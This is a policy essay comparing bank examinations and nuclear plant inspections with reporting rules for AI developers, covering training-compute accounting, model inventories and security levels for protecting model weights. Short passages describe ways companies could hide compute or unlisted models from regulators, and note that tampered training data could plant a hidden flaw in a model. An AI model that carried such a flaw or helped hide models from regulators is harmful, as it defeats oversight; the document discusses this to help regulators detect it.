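A longer public form would thus have helped outsiders tell which surviving banks would recover well, but it would have done little to show which banks were about to close. The examiner's judgment helped with both. "Judgment" here covers everything the researchers' figures left out, so it may include numbers that the examiner noticed but had no box for. There is some evidence that the term is still apt. At the 25 banks whose managers worried him, the examiner expected losses to exceed what the figures implied by about 1.3 percent of assets, while at the other banks he expected losses slightly below what the figures implied.

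The reports also show how quickly banks adjust when they know what an examiner will check. An examiner usually visited several banks in a row when he reached a town, so all but the first had some warning. Calomiris and Carlson found that the later banks had fewer loans that were legally classed as bad, which mostly meant that interest was six months overdue. A banker who knew the examiner was in town could renew such a loan or ask for more collateral. The later banks looked no better on the other measures they checked, such as cash reserves and borrowed money, presumably because those were harder to change at short notice.

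Most of these examiners were about equally strict. Only four stood out, two as tough and two as easy, so strictness varied much less than it does among modern examiners. The sample is small, but the task may also have been easier to do consistently, because estimating losses in dollars leaves less room for personal taste than giving an overall grade from 1 to 5.

Examiners could still be completely wrong, because a manager who was determined to lie could deceive them as well as falsify the bank's reports. On July 17, 1893, an examiner reported that the Indianapolis National Bank was "in excellent condition". It failed seven days later. The president had been propping up his sons' business, partly by making small loans to all its employees so that the lending looked spread among many borrowers, and he had inflated the value of the collateral. By the end of 1900, depositors had recovered only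 60 cents on the dollar.

### How early do examiners notice?

A correct warning is of little use if it comes too late. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023, when about 550 of some 10,000 American banks failed. In the last year before failure, 70 percent of the failing banks had the worst rating, a 5, and only 7 percent had a 1 or a 2. Failures that surprise examiners are therefore rare, though Silicon Valley Bank may have been one. The paper gives the bank's rating as 2, while Agarwal and colleagues report a 3, though both papers cite the Federal Reserve's own review.

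Correia and colleagues compared ratings with reported figures on profits, funding and loan growth. They used a standard score, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen bank that fails as riskier than a randomly chosen bank that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The scores below are for predictions that used only data available at the time.

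| When the bank fails | Examiners' ratings | Reported figures | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| In 2 to 3 years | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| In 4 to 5 years | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Examiners predict bank failures slightly better than the reported figures do in the final year before failure, but the figures are clearly better earlier. The final-year result slightly overstates the examiners' skill because regulators usually decide when a failing bank closes, so a rating of 5 is partly a forecast of their own decision.

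Examiners' ratings are weaker at predicting failure over longer periods mostly because they give too little weight to loan growth. Banks that expand their lending very fast are more likely to fail several years later, and four to five years ahead, loan growth alone predicts failure better than the ratings do. Yet examiners rated fast-growing banks only slightly worse than other banks, and during the credit boom of 2000 to 2007, the share of banks with bad ratings stayed historically low. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may overlook risks in good times, as investors do, or may see the risk but hesitate to hold back a growing, profitable bank because being wrong would have serious political and economic consequences. The two explanations call for different remedies, but in either case the loan growth figures that banks report each quarter would have been a useful corrective.

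Examiners' strictness also changes over time. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve's examiners were most lenient, relative to the formula, during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, and strictest in 2014, after Congress had tightened the law. They were lenient again in the years before the bank failures of 2023. Rotating examiners would not fix this, because their standards all shift together. Comparing their ratings with a formula that stays the same from year to year at least makes the shift visible.

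Examiners help keep the reported figures accurate, so a regulator could not rely on the figures for the long-term outlook and send examiners only at the end. Banks often revise reports they have already filed, and Correia and colleagues found that revisions to profits and equity jump in the month of an examination and just after it. To test whether the examinations caused the revisions, they compared state-led examinations with federal ones, which are known to be stricter, at banks that alternated between the two on a fixed schedule. Revisions rose more after the federal examinations, so the examiners must have caused at least some of them.

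Banks within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising their equity downward after an examination and a 2 percent chance of revising it upward. Revisions after examinations account for up to half of the fall in capital that failing banks reported over their last five years. Correia and colleagues therefore warn that reported figures might predict failure much less well under a regulator that examined less. A bank's reported equity is reliable partly because an examiner may check its loan files.

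### Indicators and inspections at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, tried to decide in advance what reported figures should cover and what inspections should cover. Critics had complained that its older system was overly subjective, repeated some work, and didn't always focus on what mattered most for safety. The NRC drew up a replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, in 1999 and began using it in 2000.

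The designers first listed what a plant must do to be safe, such as prevent the faults that start accidents, keep emergency equipment working, and keep the barriers around the nuclear fuel intact. They then asked, for each item, whether a number could adequately measure a plant's performance. Plants report the number where one could, and inspectors cover what the numbers leave out.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a report by the office that investigates government programs for Congress, describes how the NRC uses both reported figures and inspections to oversee nuclear plants. Every quarter, plants report figures such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns and the reliability of the sirens that warn nearby residents. Inspectors based at the plant verify these figures and also carry out their own inspections almost continuously. The NRC color-codes each problem they find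 by risk, from green for very low through white and yellow to red. It uses the findings and the figures together to place each plant in one of five categories, and plants in the worse categories get broader and deeper inspections.

This design gives inspectors less discretion over the result than bank ratings give examiners. An inspector still decides what to look at within her program. But a set procedure turns her finding into a color, and a published table turns the colors into a level of oversight, so no individual decides how much weight to give a plant's management.

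Between 2001 and 2005, inspectors made more than 4,000 findings at the country's 103 plants. About 97 percent were green, the least serious rating, such as a worker's failure to wear the right radiation detector. Of the 98 more serious findings, 86 were white and 12 were yellow or red. The reported figures flagged problems at a lower rate, with 156 of more than 30,000, or about half of one percent, outside the acceptable range. GAO doesn't settle whether this is because the plants were running well or because the limits were easy to meet. Either way, an indicator that is almost always in the acceptable range can't do much to distinguish good plants from mediocre ones.

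When a plant got worse, the inspectors GAO interviewed often blamed complacent managers, human error, or a failure to fix known problems. These are hard to capture in a quarterly figure. GAO concluded that the process was still not good enough at spotting early signs of decline, and the NRC responded by giving more attention to safety culture.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

On March 7, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor vessel's lid, which was made of six-inch-thick carbon steel. Cracked tubes had leaked cooling water containing boric acid onto the lid, and over several years the acid had eaten through to a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the cooling water would have escaped, and if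 the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

In its overall assessments, the NRC consistently regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a "good performer" during the years when the acid was probably causing damage. Those years span both the old oversight system and the new one, so the case does not reflect on the new design alone.

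The agency also had inspectors at the plant, who knew about boric acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with the same material. During a refueling stop in 2000, the plant showed the resident inspector a picture of rust and acid on the lid. But the inspectors did not know that these signs could point to a serious problem, so they did not fully report them to colleagues, some of whom might have understood. NRC officials told GAO that even if the inspectors had done so, the agency would not have acted unless someone had judged the signs to be a significant safety concern.

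The reported figures looked fine while the steel dissolved, even though inspectors were there. They had the kind of access that embedded evaluators are now asking AI companies for, but it didn't help because they didn't know how to interpret a picture of rust. The case therefore doesn't show that regulators need more inspectors. A form with a line for "boric acid on the vessel lid" might have worked better, since somebody at headquarters would have had to read the answer. But the NRC would have needed to understand the danger to write that line. It knew that cracking and corrosion could occur at plants of this type, but didn't consider them urgent enough to build into its inspections.

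The two methods also weakened each other. Because the NRC thought well of FirstEnergy, it inspected the company less and asked fewer questions. Using general performance to direct scarce inspectors is sensible, and it works well for banks. Correia and colleagues found that a bank in its last year was examined about every 177 days, compared with an average of 415. But this only works if the first impression is roughly right. When a good record hides a problem, it also leads to fewer of the inspections that might find it. Some inspections should therefore go to companies whose record gives no reason for one.

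The final decision, on when to shut the reactor down, also went badly. In 2001, after another plant had found cracked tubes, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why the reactors were safe without an inspection. Inspecting the tubes required a shutdown, so FirstEnergy asked to wait until its scheduled one at the end of March 2002, and the two sides compromised on mid-February. The NRC had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so it used guidance meant for changes to a plant's license and did not always follow it. It also calculated the risk, and it let the reactor keep running. GAO's experts found that the risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even so it was above the level the agency generally accepted.

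The NRC later required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognize the signs of boric acid. Standard requirements often come about this way, when an inspector misses something and the agency then has everyone look for it. They protect well against the same accident. GAO complained that the NRC had no plans to get better at noticing early signs of decline in general, which would help against different accidents.

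### Why the lessons may not transfer to AI

The examples above all depend on knowing what failure looks like. A bank has failed when it closes, and a loan is bad when nobody repays it. Even at Davis-Besse, GAO could check the decision against the NRC's own risk estimate. AI has no such standard, so if an inspector reported that a developer's monitoring was poor and the developer then released its model without an accident, nobody could tell whether the inspector was wrong or the developer was lucky.

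There are also far too few AI developers for studies like these. Agarwal and colleagues could detect a 4.2 percent effect because they had 13,020 examinations. Six developers examined once a year would produce 60 in a decade. Failures would be even rarer. About 0.3 percent of American banks failed each year in the period that Correia and colleagues studied, and at that rate, six developers would have one failure in about 55 years. The true rate for AI developers may be much higher, but measuring it would mean waiting for more disasters than anyone would accept. A regulator could partly make up for this by having two inspectors judge the same evidence separately, which would show how much they disagree even if no one knows which of them is right.

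The 70 percent figure shouldn't be applied to AI either. Banks' financial reports predict examiners' ratings well because banks have long reported the same items under common definitions, and examiners check them. AI developers have nothing comparable yet, so their reports would probably explain much less of what an inspector concludes. That strengthens the case for inspectors, as does the finding that bank examiners add most where the public knows least. But it also makes the inspectors' job harder, because they would have few reliable figures to check their impressions against.

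Davis-Besse is the more worrying comparison. The NRC's inspectors misread the signs even though the agency had known for several years that reactors of this type could crack and corrode. California's duty to report critical AI safety incidents has been in force for less than a year, so an inspector who sees something odd in a developer's logs will have very few past cases to help her judge whether it matters.

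## Can training compute and model inventories be reported on a standard form?

Lawmakers have so far relied on training compute more than any other figure that AI developers could report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Applying these thresholds takes little judgment. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a regulated AI company, the company's engineers and lawyers can easily see that its next training run will bring it under the law.

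Developers also know a model's training compute unusually early. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate total compute before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had proposed reporting upcoming training runs to governments as well as current ones. Safety tests can't give a warning this early, because there is no model to test yet.

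### Two ways to calculate compute

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain that processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and that working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

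training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve, typically 20 to 60 percent. If 16,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilization is 40 percent, together they do 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations after 5.6 million seconds, or about 65 days.

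These numbers are close to those for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 chips. Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ for it from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts, a difference of only about 6 percent.

A regulator can check the two methods against each other because they use different records. A developer that wanted to halve its reported figure could claim that its model had 200 billion parameters, but it would also have to claim that its chips ran for 33 days instead of 65. If it rented the chips, the cloud provider's bills would show the full 65 days. Erben and colleagues therefore want developers to report both figures. If a regulator could have only one, Erben and colleagues would prefer the figure based on chips, because it reveals less about a model's design and includes all the computation the chips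 did, even for a training method that nobody had foreseen.

This check catches large lies better than small ones. When an outsider has to guess some of the inputs, honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. Some gaps have innocent causes. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. The same chip can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so developers need to state on the form which they used.

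The European Commission lets developers choose either method and asks for two significant figures, accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could report 8.0 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's threshold. This margin hardly matters for the largest developers. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 30 percent error equals about two months of growth.

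### What counts as training?

Training compute is easy to calculate once a developer has decided which computing to include. The European Commission says it cannot list every case because methods vary so much and change so quickly. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader rule that would count nearly all the compute used in developing the final system.

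In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The adjustments clearly count as training, but the attempts also use a lot of compute. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates attempts totaling 1 trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on the best quarter of them. Generating the attempts takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and training on the best quarter takes 6 × 10²³. A developer that put only the training tokens into the formula would leave out more than half of the total. The Commission doesn't require developers to count the training of separate models that score the attempts. It does count discarded synthetic data, which suggests it would count the failed attempts too.

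Synthetic data is training material written by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. This exemption could tempt a developer to publish its own data just before using it. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might count any synthetic data the developer released in, for example, the six months before it began work on the model. When a developer buys samples from another company's model, it may not know how much compute they took and has to estimate the amount, for example from the price.

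The rule on distillation can change the reported total the most. A developer distills a model by training a smaller one on its outputs, which gives the smaller model many of the same abilities with relatively little compute. The Commission doesn't require the developer to count the compute used to train the larger model. Casper and colleagues would require it, because a developer could otherwise train a huge model, distill it and report only the small figure. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose widely quoted $6 million budget for its V3 model left out the cost of R1, a stronger model it had used to help train V3.

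There is still some confusion about whether a distilled model's compute includes that of the larger original model. Casper and colleagues describe an earlier draft of the guidelines in which the Commission did include it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the final version from Technology's Legal Edge, still includes it, but the guidelines' annex seems to contradict this. The confusion may come from the main text, where the Commission regards everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model.

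The Commission also leaves out of the count research whose only benefit was what the staff learned, such as discarded trial runs. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then move much of their work into branches that they later discard. Both the Commission and Casper and colleagues would leave out safety tests, but Casper and colleagues would also exempt training done purely to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the count doesn't discourage it. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it often makes a model more capable as well. For a standard form, Erben and colleagues have the better argument, since such an exemption would require an official to judge the purpose of every exempt activity.

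Developers sometimes combine several trained models into one. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Commission adds up the compute and gets 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model and get 10²⁵, although they admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model. When the original developer fine-tunes a model, even after release, the European Commission adds the compute to the model's total. Another company that fine-tunes the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

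In 2026, the EU's AI Office published answers to further questions about how to interpret the existing rules on compute thresholds and modified models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects more of them. So even with a formula and an annex of examples, officials settle many hard cases by talking to the developers.

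### An itemized form

A regulator can avoid much of this trouble by asking for the compute used in each activity as well as the total. Casper and colleagues propose an itemized report that describes each activity, shows the calculation and justifies any estimate or exemption. The table applies this format to an invented 40-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them generated by the 400-billion-parameter model.

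| Activity | FLOP | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | counted | counted |
| Writing the synthetic data | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | counted | counted |
| Training the larger model | 36 × 10²⁴ | left out | counted |
| Discarded trial runs | 1 × 10²⁴ | left out | counted |
| Safety tests | 0.1 × 10²⁴ | left out | left out |
| **Total** | | **3.2 × 10²⁴** | **40.2 × 10²⁴** |

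The totals differ by a factor of more than 12, and the EU's threshold lies between them. If the form asked only for a total, an official would not know which rule a company had followed. With the itemized form, she can calculate both totals and recalculate old reports if the rule on distillation changes again, so the form should remain usable as definitions of training compute change.

The form still needs a new row whenever developers invent a new kind of training. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers a reason to design models that meet its wording but avoid its purpose. They suspect that regulators could have to keep updating the definition of total training compute indefinitely.

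### What compute no longer shows

Lawmakers chose compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, which depends partly on the choice of how to weight different levels of capability.

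Suppose the best model today took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year, another developer could do so in two years with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above the EU's threshold. If it falls tenfold a year, 10²⁴ would be enough. If it falls 60-fold a year, the developer would need less than 3 × 10²², and far more companies could afford that.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the legal compute threshold, but growth in the largest training runs is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which is more realistic than tracking a fixed level of danger. But at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about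 17 months, so the threshold would soon have to rise again. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

A developer can also make a model more capable after training by using more computing power when the model runs (inference), so that it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times and chooses the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that such a model might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training for an ability that would take 10²⁶ in a model that answers in one pass. It also finds that none of the legal thresholds it compares attaches any duty to inference. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold.

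A form could include the total compute a developer uses for inference, but most of that may go to customers' routine questions. The compute a model can use on a single difficult task would be more relevant to its abilities, and this depends partly on how much the user is willing to pay.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should instead compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the main training run, before reinforcement learning. Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster.

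People disagree about what caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer gw (2026) thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, combining larger runs with two years of ordinary research. If OpenAI had also published the compute for each model, outsiders could tell whether the acceleration came mainly from larger runs or from better methods. Compute by itself has become a weaker guide to capability, but it is still useful when an official can compare it with a measure of results.

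Pretraining loss would be hard to standardize. Officials could compare two companies' figures only if both companies used the same test text, and OpenAI took its test text from its own code. If a regulator published a common text, developers could train on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies with Anthropic's figures and welcomes shared measures, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A developer could therefore greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

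### What a model inventory would contain

A regulator also needs to know which models a company has. An inventory could give each model an identifier and record its parent model, the date the company finished it, its compute, where it runs, who can use it, and whether the company has released it.

The table shows these fields for an invented company with a base model, two fine-tuned versions of it, and a newer model that only its staff can use.

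| Field | Base model | Chat version | Coding version | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A-1 | A-1-chat | A-1-code | B-1 |
| Parent model | none | A-1 | A-1 | none |
| Date finished | March 2 | April 20 | June 8 | September 30 |
| Compute added (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 20 × 10²⁵ |
| Total, including parent | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 20 × 10²⁵ |
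| Where it runs | own data center | two cloud providers | two cloud providers | own data center |
| Who can use it | 40 researchers | the public | paying customers | 300 staff |
| Release status | unreleased | released | released | unreleased |

The inventory needs both compute rows. Each model's total shows whether it has crossed a legal threshold, but the four totals add up to 31.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP because they count the base model three times. The company used 24.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

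The parent field can also be misleading. B-1 has no parent because the company trained it from scratch, but suppose the coding version wrote some of B-1's training data. If someone later found a hidden flaw in the coding version, an official would want to know that B-1 might have inherited it. The form should therefore include a field for models that supplied training data.

A list of products would leave out B-1, even though it took nearly five times as much compute as the best released model. The EU's AI Act may still cover it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. The European Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential for providing a product or service to others. Whether B-1 meets this test depends on what the 300 staff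 do with it.

### When does a changed model become a new one?

Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and they may deploy a slightly retrained version every week. If a company updated three products weekly and listed each update separately, its inventory would grow by 156 entries a year, most of them nearly identical.

The European Commission avoids this by counting everything a developer builds on one large pretraining run as one model. By this definition, the invented company has two models, A-1 and B-1. The rule is easy to apply as long as developers train in distinct runs, but Erben and colleagues point out that a model could one day train continuously, with no clear start. Even now, an official who saw only one entry for A-1 might not notice that the coding version had gained new abilities in June.

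The EU's one-third rule for outside companies would not help much here. A third of A-1's compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but Casper and colleagues note that modest further work can substantially change what a highly capable model can do. They suggest that policymakers may want to regulate model families or developers instead of individual models.

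An inventory could combine the two approaches by giving each family one entry and adding a line whenever a version changes enough. For example, a company could add a line when a version's total compute had grown 1 percent since the last line, or when it changed the model's safeguards or available tools. If each weekly update added 0.1 percent, the company would add a line for each product about every ten weeks, or about 15 lines a year across all products instead of 156. It would log other updates internally.

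The 1 percent is arbitrary, and a tiny amount of training can have a large effect. An inspector should therefore look at a few of the updates the company did not list.

### What the EU and banks already ask for

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice can use its Model Documentation Form to record the information the AI Act requires. The European Commission says this documentation must describe a model's architecture, training process, data, and computing and energy use. The company must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request.

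Such a form can contain far more about one model than an inventory would. But companies have to prepare this documentation only for models they place on the market, and the AI Office has to know a model exists before requesting its documentation. With an inventory that covered unreleased models, the AI Office would know what to request.

American banks have for years kept inventories of the statistical models they use for tasks such as deciding who gets a loan or estimating how much they could lose in a crisis. Regulators told them in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to list the models they were using, were developing or had recently retired. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, describes how each model had a named owner, an independent validator and set performance limits. AI developers could easily name an owner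 for each model, which would give an inspector someone to question. They could also list models still in development.

On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced this 15-year-old guidance and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They evidently doubted that rules written for ordinary statistical models would suit these systems, which is a reason for caution about fixing detailed rules for them in advance. But the guidance covers how banks should test and manage their models as well as how they should list them, so the exclusion does not show that banks can't list generative and agentic AI.

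The American Banker article expects examiners to keep asking how banks control their AI. It also asks whether a bank could list every AI tool its employees use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on office computers. A bank's inventory could have an accurate entry for every approved tool and still omit these extensions and accounts. When several agents use one another's output, a list of separate models may not show who is responsible for the result.

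### What an inspector must still check

Most of the inventory's fields suit a standard form, though some do better than others on the five tests of definition, checking, comparison, durability and resistance to gaming.

| Field | How well it suits a form | What an inspector should check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, date and release status | Passes all five tests if the form defines a version | Whether the company has combined versions that differ in important ways |
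| Parent model | Passes if it includes models that supplied training data | Training records for models that supposedly have no parent |
| Compute | Passes the first four tests if itemized, but companies can lower it without lowering the risk | How the company classified its training runs, and what it left out |
| Where it runs | Passes if the form sets a date for the answer | Cloud bills and deployment records |
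| Who can use it | Easy to count, but hard to compare because access can mean many things | What the users and their agents can actually do with the model |

A company could fill in every field on the form correctly and still leave out a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on companies' self-reported compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check whether companies have disclosed every relevant training run.

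An inspector can start by comparing the model inventory with the company's chips. If the company has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilization is 40 percent, the chips do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the inventory accounts for 2.0 × 10²⁶ of these, the other 1.1 × 10²⁶ may have been used to serve customers, but they would also be enough to train an unlisted model above California's threshold. The inspector can ask for records of how they were used. To make this comparison, the inspector must know about all the company's chips, including any it rents abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to identify their large customers, but about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate.

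Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This might reveal a hidden training run or an undeclared larger model from which the reported one was distilled. But if honest developers can cut the compute they need several times a year, the method will produce many false alarms.

Neither method would find a small fine-tuned version, such as a copy of A-1 without its safeguards, because making one takes so little computing. To look for these, an inspector could draw up her own list before seeing the company's. Examiners in *The Frontier Scenario* similarly make their own estimates of figures on automated research and compare them with the company's reports.

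Suppose a company lists 40 model versions, and an inspector finds 20 by searching access logs and talking to engineers. If 16 of her 20 are on the company's list, the list probably covers about 80 percent of all versions. The total would then be about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, so about ten versions are missing from the list, including the four she found. This estimate assumes that unlisted versions are as easy for her to find as listed ones. If the company has deliberately hidden a model, it has probably kept it out of the logs too, and the inspector may learn of it only from an employee.

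## Can security be judged from a list of controls?

A frontier model's weights are its parameters, which fill terabytes of storage. The research organization RAND (2024) explains why a thief would want them. Building a model like GPT-4 took data, expertise and a reported $78 million of computing. Someone with a stolen copy needs only the chips to run it and a description of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. Running it would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at 2024 prices. Nobody could monitor or restrict how the thief used it.

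Developers also need to protect their research methods and internal systems. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. Tampering is a danger as well as theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who can tamper with training data could plant a hidden flaw in the model.

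### How attackers become a checklist

A security control is any measure that protects a system, such as a lock, a password rule or a background check. RAND worked out which controls a developer needs by starting with the attackers. It defined five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
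| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Several people must approve sensitive access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The network has no outside connection (Thiergart and colleagues) |

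RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with guns. With the help of 32 experts, it scored how feasible each attack was for each type of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A control against an attack generally went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that attack. For example, eight attacks scored 1 for everyone except state hackers, so a company needs defenses against those attacks only at SL4 or SL5. The experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers, so the lists of controls are least certain at the highest levels.

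RAND said its lists were not a complete standard or a compliance regime, but others have since built on them. Thiergart and colleagues lead a task force that is turning SL5 into a standard, with input from security staff at the AI companies. Their first draft, from March 2026, covers only controls that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have drawn up five similar levels for research methods.

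The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes its wording from SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. Many entries in the catalogue have blanks for each organization to fill in. One requires entry vestibules at locations the organization chooses, and the draft specifies every entrance and exit of the secure area. But for dual authorization, which requires two people to approve an action, the draft mostly lets each company decide which actions to include. Two developers could therefore both report having dual authorization, even if one requires it for every use of the weights and the other only for deleting them. A regulator that wants comparable answers has to fill in the blanks itself.

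NIST is preparing versions of the catalogue for AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* includes plans for versions covering AI agents and AI developers, but so far NIST has published only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. Companies do not have to use these versions.

### Five controls on a form

The table turns five controls from the SL5 draft into questions that a regulator could put on a form.

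| Control | Question on the form | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorization | Do copying, moving and changing model weights each require two people's approval? | The approval system's settings on a set date |
| Authorized software | Do the machines that hold the weights block every program that is not on an approved list? | The list, the date of its last review and the blocking settings |
| Two-person rule | Must two authorized people be present whenever anyone is in the secure area? | The written rule, the list of authorized people and the door records |
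| Entry vestibules | How many entrances does the secure area have, and how many have interlocking doors? | Floor plans and photographs |
| Insider-threat program | Which senior official runs the program, and which departments take part? | The official's appointment, the team's members and its procedures |

The question about vestibules is the easiest to standardize, because an outsider can count the doors and they will probably still be there next year. The question about the insider-threat program is much weaker, because a company could appoint an official and write the procedures in a week without monitoring for threats. The regulator would also have to guard the completed forms, since every "no" would reveal a missing control to an attacker.

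### What other industries learned

RAND has also studied how to make AI developers adopt such controls. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, hospitals, defense contractors and payment cards, then sets out four options for AI.

| Option | Who takes part | How overseers check | Expected security |
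|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, quarterly risk reports and government penetration tests | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Automated scans and outside audits | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Automated scans and outside audits | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that volunteer | No formal checks | Low |

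A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break in. Under government-enforced standards, which burden companies most, the government would run these tests to check whether companies comply. Under self-regulation, it could offer them to companies as help.

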